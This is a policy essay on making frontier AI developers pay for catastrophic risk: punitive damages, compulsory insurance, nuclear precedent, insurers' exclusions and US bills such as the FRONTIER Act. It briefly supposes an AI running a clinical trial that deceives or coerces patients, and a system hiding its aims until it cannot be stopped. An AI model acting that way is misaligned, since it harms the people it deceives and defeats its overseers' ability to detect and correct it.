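Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, but investors could refuse to provide it after a disaster. The start-ups' finances change fast, so this part of the analysis quickly goes out of date.

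A large enough catastrophe would make any company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. Weil told the podcast AXRP that insurance policies currently tend to cover at most about $10bn. American regulators value a life at about $10m when they weigh costs and benefits, so at that value $10bn would cover about 1,000 deaths. If a model killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt and most of the victims' families would receive nothing. If the catastrophe destroyed the legal system or the human race, nobody could sue at all.

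### Weil's punitive damages

Because nobody can collect after such a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk earlier, in smaller cases that resemble it. Ordinary damages compensate victims for their losses. Courts can add punitive damages, normally to punish or deter especially bad behaviour. Weil would use them to make a developer pay for risking a worse outcome that did not happen.

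*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients' injuries are limited, but the company had released a system that would deceive people to reach a goal. A more capable system with the same fault, or the same system with broader goals, might have done far more damage.

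Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1bn. The same kind of failure will also cause an average of ten smaller injuries, each worth $5m in compensation. Weil would spread the $1bn over those ten cases, adding $100m in punitive damages to each victim's $5m. The developer then expects to pay $1.05bn, which equals all the harm it expects to cause. It has a reason to spend up to that amount on making the model safe, even though nobody could sue it after the catastrophe.

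The ten cases may not all say equally much about the catastrophic risk, so Weil weights them. The punitive damages in one case, *S*, are

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect compensation for, here $1bn. *C*<sub>P</sub> is this victim's compensation and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total for all the smaller cases, so the first fraction is $5m / $50m, or a tenth. The second fraction compares elasticities. *E*<sub>P</sub> is how much the precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average across all the cases. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%.

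Suppose five of the ten cases involve deception, with an elasticity of 1, and five involve careless mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. Each deception case then carries $167m in punitive damages and each careless mistake $33m, and the total is still $1bn. The pharmacy customer's case would probably have a low elasticity, because better medical training data would do little to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

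The line between compensatory and punitive damages depends on how much a developer could pay. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion in his paper but told AXRP that courts should start lower. If a developer then proved that it could insure itself for $100 billion, only the risk of harms above that amount would count toward punitive damages.

If all the punitive damages went to a victim with a $5m injury, she would receive far more than she lost. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers sending part of them to an AI safety fund instead. The developer would pay the same amount either way, so its incentive would not change. He also discusses announcing the rule before the first suitable case, so that developers take it into account while they can still change their plans.

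### Limits on the ratio and doubts about the estimates

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil's scheme depends on awarding them even when the developer showed neither, so a court or legislature would have to change that rule.

The Constitution is harder to change. Due process limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and the Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would satisfy it. In the $10 trillion example, the ratio is 20 to 1. If courts capped it at 9 to 1, each victim could receive $45m in punitive damages, and the developer would expect to pay $450m for $1bn of catastrophic risk. On average, the ratio the formula requires is the catastrophic risk divided by the total compensation in the smaller cases. The limit therefore weakens Weil's scheme most where it is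 most needed, when a model rarely hurts anyone but could cause a disaster.

Juries would also need a figure for *N*. Weil suggests that specialists test the model for particular routes to catastrophe, estimating how likely it is to be capable of each one and how likely it would be to take that route if it could. If they put both probabilities at 1%, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. If the second probability is really 0.01%, the combined chance is 1 in a million, and the right award in each of the ten cases is $1m, not $100m. Weil treats the sum over all the tested routes as a minimum, because there may be routes nobody thought of.

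He expects each side to bring its own experts, and repeats his argument that juries need only be roughly right on average. That argument is weaker here than for ordinary injuries. A court can check an estimate of lost wages against a victim's payslips. When a 1 in 10,000 risk did not materialise, the court has nothing to check the estimate against, so nobody would find out if juries consistently put such risks ten times too high or too low.

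Hindsight makes *N* even harder to estimate. *N* is meant to be the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or released the model, given what the developer knew or should have known. A jury that has just heard about deceived patients may judge that catastrophe was more likely than anyone could have known at the time. Weil writes that experts should not raise their estimates just because the injury happened, although he told AXRP that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have noticed.

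Even correct awards may exceed what the developer can pay. A developer with $200m that owed ten awards of $105m could pay the first in full but not the second, so Weil's proposal does not remove the need to make developers hold money or insurance.

### Disasters without smaller warnings

Weil's formula works only if there are smaller cases in which courts can award the damages. If there is only a 10% chance of a single smaller injury, the court would have to award $10bn in that case to make the developer expect to pay $1bn, and the award would reach the limit of what Weil thinks a company can insure. Some catastrophes may happen without any smaller case first. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen might succeed the first time, and a system that was hiding its aims might behave well until nobody could stop it.

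Weil's practical advice can also leave developers expecting to pay too little. He proposes measuring the total compensable harm by what the system has actually done, since he expects companies to withdraw it once the problem is known. If the system has caused one injury, damages in that case would cover the whole $1bn of catastrophic risk. But if that injury had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer expected to pay just $100m for that risk. The difference between actual and expected harm is small where smaller cases are common. For open-weight models, the total harm may never be final, because their developers cannot withdraw them.

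A developer could also try to prevent the visible failures without reducing the underlying danger. Suppose it trains its model not to deceive patients, which prevents five of the ten injuries but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The formula raises the punitive damages in each remaining case to $200m, so the total stays at $1bn and the developer saves only $25m in compensation. The formula works well up to this point. But if the developer prevents every one of the smaller injuries, it pays no punitive damages, so preventing the last one saves it $1bn. Weil acknowledges this exception, which gives a careless developer a strong incentive to produce a model that looks harmless in every ordinary use. Outsiders would then lose the warnings that the smaller failures had provided.

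### When compulsory insurance makes companies safer

Compulsory insurance addresses more moderate disasters, where the developer cannot pay the full award but an insurer can. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Suppose the law requires the developer with $200m to buy insurance for another $800m. If the insurer can see whether the developer has installed the safeguard, it charges $80m without the safeguard and $40m with it, ignoring overheads and profit. The developer's own expected losses add $20m without the safeguard and $10m with it. Its total expected cost is therefore $100m without the safeguard and $50m with it, the same as for a developer able to pay the full $1bn.

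If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has installed the safeguard, it may charge $80m either way. The developer then has little reason to install it, because it costs $40m and saves only $10m of the developer's own money. But the premium still deters the $70m release by making it unprofitable. Trout argues more generally that a crude premium based on a company's size and business can discourage excessive risk-taking even if it does not reward any particular precaution.

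Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by leaving the company with part of the loss, inspecting the company, or refusing cover unless it takes certain precautions. Trout collects evidence on when these efforts succeed. In studies of pollution, insurance sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution but reduced rare, severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Insurers pay more attention to a few large policies than to thousands of small ones. Specialist insurers and mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure, tend to prevent losses better than general insurers.

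Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide evidence of carelessness, as some cyber insurers have done by having lawyers keep damaging information confidential. Under strict liability, hiding that evidence gains the customer much less, so preventing the harm becomes the better investment. A single insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research, since no competitor can take over its newly safer customers by charging less.

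Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though he states that his employer did not fund the research. He would require only the few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, for at least about $2bn each, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The largest companies could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have no independent reason to restrain the parent. He does not recommend a general requirement to insure AI, since he thinks that making many companies carry about $100m of cover, with exclusions for catastrophes, would achieve almost nothing.

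He expects insurers to refuse. He found in conversations with them that some might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $300m policy would cost $18m to $30m. The market would probably fail above about $500m. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers offer the cover jointly if the developers did not.

It is uncertain whether any insurer could price the risk. Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, while business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can cope with known dangers even if they cannot measure them precisely, but fail with dangers they have not thought of. Advanced AI could produce both kinds of danger.

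He argues that the judgment-proof problem may not be the largest one for the leading developers. He doubts that their chief executives would act very differently if they had to hold $20bn in cash. Competition for market share, overconfidence and the temptation to leave safety research to rivals affect rich companies as well as poor ones. An insurance premium can partly counter these pressures by charging developers now for a disaster that might be years away. But even a $2bn policy would cover only 0.02% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so compulsory insurance alone does not replace Weil's punitive damages.

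### The nuclear precedent

The United States already combines strict liability with compulsory insurance for nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to the end of 2065.

Reactor owners must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A resident therefore doesn't have to work out whether the owner or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. In return, the law caps what the owners pay.

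Each reactor site carries $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158m per reactor. After a $5bn accident, for example, the site's insurance would pay the first $500m and each reactor's owner would owe about $47m. With a possible 5% surcharge, the insurance and the owners' payments can provide about $16.3bn in total. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

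The private insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1m. It also reports that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet used up the first layer of insurance.

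Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk of accidents reasonably well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. A later study based on actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Their pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and it charges more where they find problems.

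A legal cap on liability affects a company's incentives in the same way as being unable to pay. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The US cap for an accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8bn. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money and may receive it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Trout would accept a high cap for AI because he thinks companies stop taking extra precautions once the possible loss is large enough. That is plausible if paying up to the cap could ruin the company, but not if the company could easily afford it.

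An AI pool would also have fewer members. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15bn at $158m each, while five frontier developers would have to pay $3bn each. But five companies could watch one another more closely, and would have good reason to, since each would share the cost of the others' accidents. The nuclear law also places liability on the reactor's operator rather than its designer, whereas Trout would place it on the AI developer, whose position is closer to the designer's. Reactor owners also need a licence and face government inspection, so nobody can credit their safety record to insurance alone.

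### What insurers would cover in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers were trying to reduce their coverage of AI risks while scholars discussed requiring developers to buy more insurance. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, published three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI from a business's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Berkley, an insurer, went further and drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

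Insurers do not have to use the standard exclusions, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many traditional policies still cover losses involving AI. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to do so, according to *The coverage gap*. Some cyber insurers now promise to cover certain AI failures, but the amounts can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5m cyber policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

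The exclusions can make the judgment-proof problem worse for ordinary injuries. If the software firm in the pharmacy example has few assets and its insurer adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal, the customer may win her case against the firm but have nothing to collect. The same could happen with a small pharmacy that runs the assistant.

Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one expensive case. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single company, but not 10,000 claims caused by the same mistake in one widely used model. If 100 pharmacy chains use the same assistant, one bad update could injure customers at all of them in the same week, and an insurer that covered every chain would face all the claims together. Some policies therefore exclude failures that affect many customers at the same time.

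New specialist cover is growing from a low base. Munich Re offers up to $50m for errors by AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo, another AI insurer, both work with the Lloyd's of London market. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they set a price, which means the developer has to let an outsider examine its system. Testudo's chief executive said that the largest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest because he sells AI insurance, but his account agrees with what insurers told Trout.

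Little is public about the developers' own insurance policies. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the figure came from unnamed people and another person called it much too high, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. Even $300m was only 0.5% of the roughly $60bn OpenAI had raised from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

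OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5bn settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had also discussed putting investors' money into a captive insurer. A captive with enough money in it would help victims get paid, but it would not bring in the outside examiner that Trout wants, and it would not satisfy his proposed law.

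## Combining liability with regulation

Compulsory insurance charges a developer for risk before anyone suffers harm, but the developer still decides whether to release its model. A regulator can overrule that decision. In a 2024 Lawfare article, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung called for government regulation of frontier AI, with tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation was in place. Weil replied in Lawfare the same year that tort law should be the centrepiece and that other policies should fill its gaps.

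Both sides would use both liability and regulation, but they disagree about what courts and regulators can each do. Weil accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for some open-weight releases and for protecting models against foreign governments' hackers.

### What courts and regulators can know

Regulators writing a safety rule must estimate the danger before a model fails, while a jury decides after the failure has revealed something about it. Weil argues that this puts the jury in a better position to judge the danger. He expects agencies to make some rules too strict and others too lax.

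This argument works best for failures that happen often and do limited damage. After a catastrophe, what a jury learns comes too late to help the people an earlier rule would have protected.

How much a regulator knows also depends on its powers. California's frontier AI law makes large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that xAI complied by publishing a short, general framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency that could set a minimum standard and require outside auditors to see the company's records would learn much more. It would also need money; the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, has a budget of $15m a year.

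### Acting before harm occurs

In response to the complaint that courts are slow, Weil proposes that legislatures announce strict liability in advance. This gives up one of tort law's advantages, that courts can apply it without waiting for a legislature. If lawmakers have to act first, they could set up a regulator instead.

Governments can act faster than courts, but they don't always act well. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls this a heavy-handed improvisation under powers Congress never designed for frontier AI.

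The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would give the government a more orderly version of this power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Tort law offers nothing comparable to most people who are in danger but not yet injured.

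Van der Merwe and his co-authors also worried that an overconfident developer might ignore the threat of lawsuits. Weil would require such a developer to persuade an insurer to cover a dangerous model before deploying it. He admits that this combines liability with prior regulation.

### Races between developers

Weil's clearest concession is that liability would probably not cover harm that one developer causes by putting pressure on another. Suppose Meta releases an open-weight model, and Chinese labs learn enough from it to approach the frontier. OpenAI rushes in response, takes less care and releases a system that injures someone. Meta contributed to the injury, but Weil considers it implausible that any court would hold Meta liable, because the chain of causes is too long and runs through several independent decisions.

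Liability can fail to stop a race even if each developer pays for all the harm its own model causes. Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth $1bn to whichever releases first and nothing to the other. Both will release their models. If they both finish testing, or both skip it, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips testing, it wins. Skipping also adds $300m to the expected harm from a developer's model, and strict liability makes the developer pay that in full. The table gives one developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

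| | Rival finishes testing | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes testing | 500 | 0 |
| Skips testing | 700 | 200 |

Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and expect to make $200m each, when they could have made $500m each if both had tested. Liability would end the race only if the extra damages exceeded $500m. A rule that made both companies test would leave both better off and prevent $600m of expected harm, but it would have to bind every serious competitor, including foreign ones.

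*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists situations besides political disinformation that lawsuits handle poorly. Governments are often immune from suit, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. A developer can also move to a country with weaker liability rules and keep few assets where its victims live.

Developers will also do too little safety research, because they gain when it reduces their own damages but not when other companies use their discoveries, without paying, to prevent accidents. Weil would use prizes and public funding to encourage more research. These exceptions are large enough that calling tort law the centrepiece seems to overstate its role, at least for the most capable systems. His argument is stronger for cases where a developer's own model injures identifiable people.

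### Using a broken safety rule as proof

Regulation can make lawsuits easier for claimants to win. American courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. The claimant still has to prove that the breach caused her injury.

Combining liability with regulation helps most when claimants could not otherwise discover what the developer did. In the $70m example, the developer installed a $40m safeguard only if claimants had more than a 40% chance of proving that it was missing. If their chance is 20%, the developer expects to make $50m by omitting the safeguard and $30m by installing it, so it omits it. Now suppose a statute requires the safeguard, and an auditor's report raises the claimants' chance to 70%. The developer would then expect to make nothing by omitting the safeguard,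 so it would install it even without the threat of regulatory fines.

Existing frontier AI laws would rarely help the pharmacy customer in this way. They are meant to prevent catastrophes, which the FRONTIER Act defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of property damage, in one incident. A developer could argue that a rule against such disasters was not meant to prevent one person's poisoning. Many of the duties also concern paperwork. If a developer reported an incident two weeks late, for example, a claimant would have to show that a punctual report would have prevented her injury.

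Another weakness of laws that make a company follow its own published framework is that they reward vague promises unless a regulator sets a minimum standard. Claimants can enforce a promise to run a specific test, but a promise to "consider appropriate testing" gives them almost nothing to enforce.

### When compliance is a defence

Developers would like compliance with regulations to protect them in court. Under the usual American rule, a company can use its compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. A legislature could go further and presume that a compliant developer was careful unless the claimant proves otherwise, or it could bar the claim completely.

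Suppose a regulator requires the developer in the $70m example to run $10m of tests, which reduce the chance of causing $1bn of harm from 10% to 9%. The regulator does not require the $40m safeguard, which would halve the remaining risk. If compliance is a complete defence, the developer runs only the tests, keeps $60m and leaves others with $90m of expected harm. If compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, a court can still find the developer negligent for omitting the safeguard, so the developer installs it, keeps $20m and leaves others with $45m of expected harm.

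A complete defence is therefore only as good as the regulator's list of precautions. It suits a mature industry better than one whose safety methods are still being researched. But it gives developers certainty, and a legislature can offer it to companies that accept duties they would otherwise resist or that a state cannot enforce abroad.

A safe harbour makes that exchange voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government license private bodies to certify developers, which would then receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar idea in California's SB 813 in 2025. The bill would originally have let the state's attorney general approve private certifiers and given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Its sponsor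 was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. Legislators later amended the bill, so the law signed in September 2026 may differ from the 2025 version on this defence.

The obvious danger is that certifiers will be lenient. Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that requires outside audits of the largest developers but lets them choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, so that in time only the prospect of a lawsuit will discourage a company from hiring one that approves everything. A safe harbour would remove that deterrent, because a certificate from the most lenient approved auditor would protect a developer as fully as a certificate from the strictest.

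Legislators could reduce the danger by withdrawing the shield from any developer that misled its auditor or behaved recklessly, and by letting the government, not the developer, assign the auditor. They could also make a careless auditor pay part of the damages. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would instead have made licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The government could still have revoked a bad auditor's licence.

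### Bills with and without a shield

Other bills would require less than certification. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from many claims over mistakes made by professionals who use AI, such as doctors and lawyers, if the developer published details of the model's design and limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness. This makes some sense where a trained professional can check the output, but a patient harmed by a mistake cannot control whether the doctor checks it.

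Illinois's SB 3444 (2026) would have shielded frontier developers from liability for very large harms, including the deaths of 100 people, if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers that published the reports would therefore not have faced ordinary negligence claims for the largest potential harms. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm act would do nearly the opposite, imposing strict liability at the same number of deaths.

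Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, combines regulation and liability without offering developers a shield from lawsuits. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. High-risk systems would also need annual independent audits, and developers of advanced systems that avoided federal evaluations could be fined at least $1m a day. If an audit found a serious fault, a claimant could try to use the report in court. But the audits would look mainly for bias and viewpoint discrimination, so many would be of little use to someone with a physical injury.

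### What the Great American AI Act would displace

Congress can also block, or "preempt", state law, which matters for liability because most American tort law is state law. Trahan and Obernolte released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors.

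The draft would not have displaced ordinary tort claims. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft did not alter state common-law remedies, which are those developed by judges, such as negligence. The draft also preserved general laws and state rules on how businesses deploy and use AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that product liability claims would survive. The pharmacy customer could therefore still sue the developer, the software firm and the pharmacy chain.

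The draft posed a greater threat to state statutes written specifically for AI developers. Trahan's office listed as threatened the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of the California law that requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. Voluntary federal standards would have replaced the marking requirement. The draft would thus have preserved a victim's right to sue but removed some of the evidence of where a fake came from.

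The effect on new liability statutes is less clear. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just how it is described. The Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a court might block the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm act, since it imposes strict liability on the development and training of models. New Jersey's A5607 would have a better chance of surviving because it applies to chatbots already in use. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* warns that the boundary between development and use is hard to draw if a company can obey a chatbot law only by changing how it trains the model.

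A clause that preserves common-law claims does not protect all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car that had no driver's airbag. The federal statute preserved common-law liability, but the claim conflicted with a federal standard that was meant to let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal rule gave it a choice of safeguards and a jury then held the developer liable for its choice.

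*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that industry groups including the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that overriding the states would be a "generational mistake" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the effort in general but objected to what it called an aggressive auditing regime.

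The draft never became a single bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the drafters split it up because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. That bill has a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports.

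According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws, which should include negligence, but the summary does not name common-law remedies as the June draft did. The omission could matter because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked many tort claims over devices that regulators had approved. A developer could similarly argue that a verdict requiring more outside audits imposes a new obligation. Congress could prevent this argument by adding a sentence that expressly preserves common-law remedies.

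Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she proposed a federal floor that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the new text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, would reject a bill that stops states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

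The industry argues for one national rule on grounds of cost. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said on 1 December that inconsistent state laws are hardest on small businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, replied that a three-year ban on state action is "a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point is fair for chatbot rules that apply to thousands of companies, but weaker for frontier safety laws, which apply to a handful of very large ones.

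### What lawsuits changed in other fields

Nobody has measured whether liability makes AI developers more careful. Medicine has the most research on whether liability makes people more careful, and the results are mixed. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 16 on childbirth, nine found no significant link between the risk of lawsuits and patients' outcomes, and seven found limited evidence of one. Of the 20 on deaths in other kinds of care, 15 found no link.

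Some of the better-designed studies do find that malpractice liability affects patient safety. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, compared hospitals in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals elsewhere, and found that patient safety gradually worsened after the caps. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that complications rose after states capped damages but fell when states limited joint and several liability. One explanation for the fall is that doctors could no longer rely on a richer hospital to pay their share. This supports the worry that joint liability can make a company less careful if someone else will pay for the harm it causes.

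Doctors' response to liability may be a poor guide to how AI developers would respond. Most doctors have insurance whose price depends little on their own record, so a lawsuit costs them less than it would cost a company that pays for its own losses.

No-fault insurance, which limits accident victims' right to sue, provided a natural experiment on whether liability makes drivers more careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%. Loughran's 2001 study for RAND, a research organisation, found no such increase. Drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a reason to be careful that a software company lacks.

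Liability can drive companies to stop making a useful product. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three American manufacturers to withdraw. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. A vaccine protects many people who never buy it, so the case supports Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability can discourage products that benefit people other than their buyers.

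The clearest result comes from workplace safety regulation in California, where the state agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. But inspectors knew what makes a sawmill safe, and nobody yet knows the equivalent for frontier AI. The experiment therefore supports regulation that enforces known precautions more than it supports Van der Merwe and his co-authors' broader case.

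### When the fear of lawsuits discourages testing

Ramakrishnan worries that liability makes developers avoid looking for danger, and a simple numerical example can illustrate this. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a certain flaw, and testing for it costs the developer $1m. If the flaw exists, it will cause an expected $50m of harm unless the developer removes it, which costs $30m.

If the developer tests, it expects to spend $1m plus 20% of $30m, or $7m. If it does not test, the expected harm is 20% of $50m, or $10m, so the test is worth its cost. But under negligence, victims have to prove that the developer was careless. If they would succeed only one time in five, a developer that does not test expects to pay $2m, which is $5m less than it would spend if it tested.

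Under strict liability, the developer would instead expect to pay the full $10m if it did not test, so it would spend the $7m on testing. A negligence rule that presumed carelessness whenever a standard test was missing would have the same effect. Both remedies would do less to encourage record-keeping than testing, because an internal report can still help a claimant prove causation or justify punitive damages. The presumption of carelessness would also do little where the relevant test has not yet been developed.

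Legislators can instead require developers to disclose risks and incidents, rather than leave the decision to them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside organisation would continually assess the largest developers and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the government within 72 hours. All developers of frontier models would have to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1m a day for violations. A company that hid an incident to avoid a lawsuit would then risk a fine as well, although the deterrent effect would depend on how likely the company was to be caught.

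Employees are the people most likely to find out, and the June draft protected them poorly. It prohibited retaliation against those who reported a violation of federal law, but Bullock objects that it did not protect those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. He considers this gap important because legal development could create such dangers. Trahan's office signalled that it might close the gap.

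Another remedy is to keep safety reports out of court. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to share analyses of their mistakes with patient safety organisations, and claimants generally cannot use those analyses as evidence, though the patient's original medical records remain available. A similar rule would suit AI. A developer could tell the government frankly why its safeguards failed without giving claimants an admission to use against it, but claimants could still obtain its logs and test results. If those were protected too, a company could hide damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

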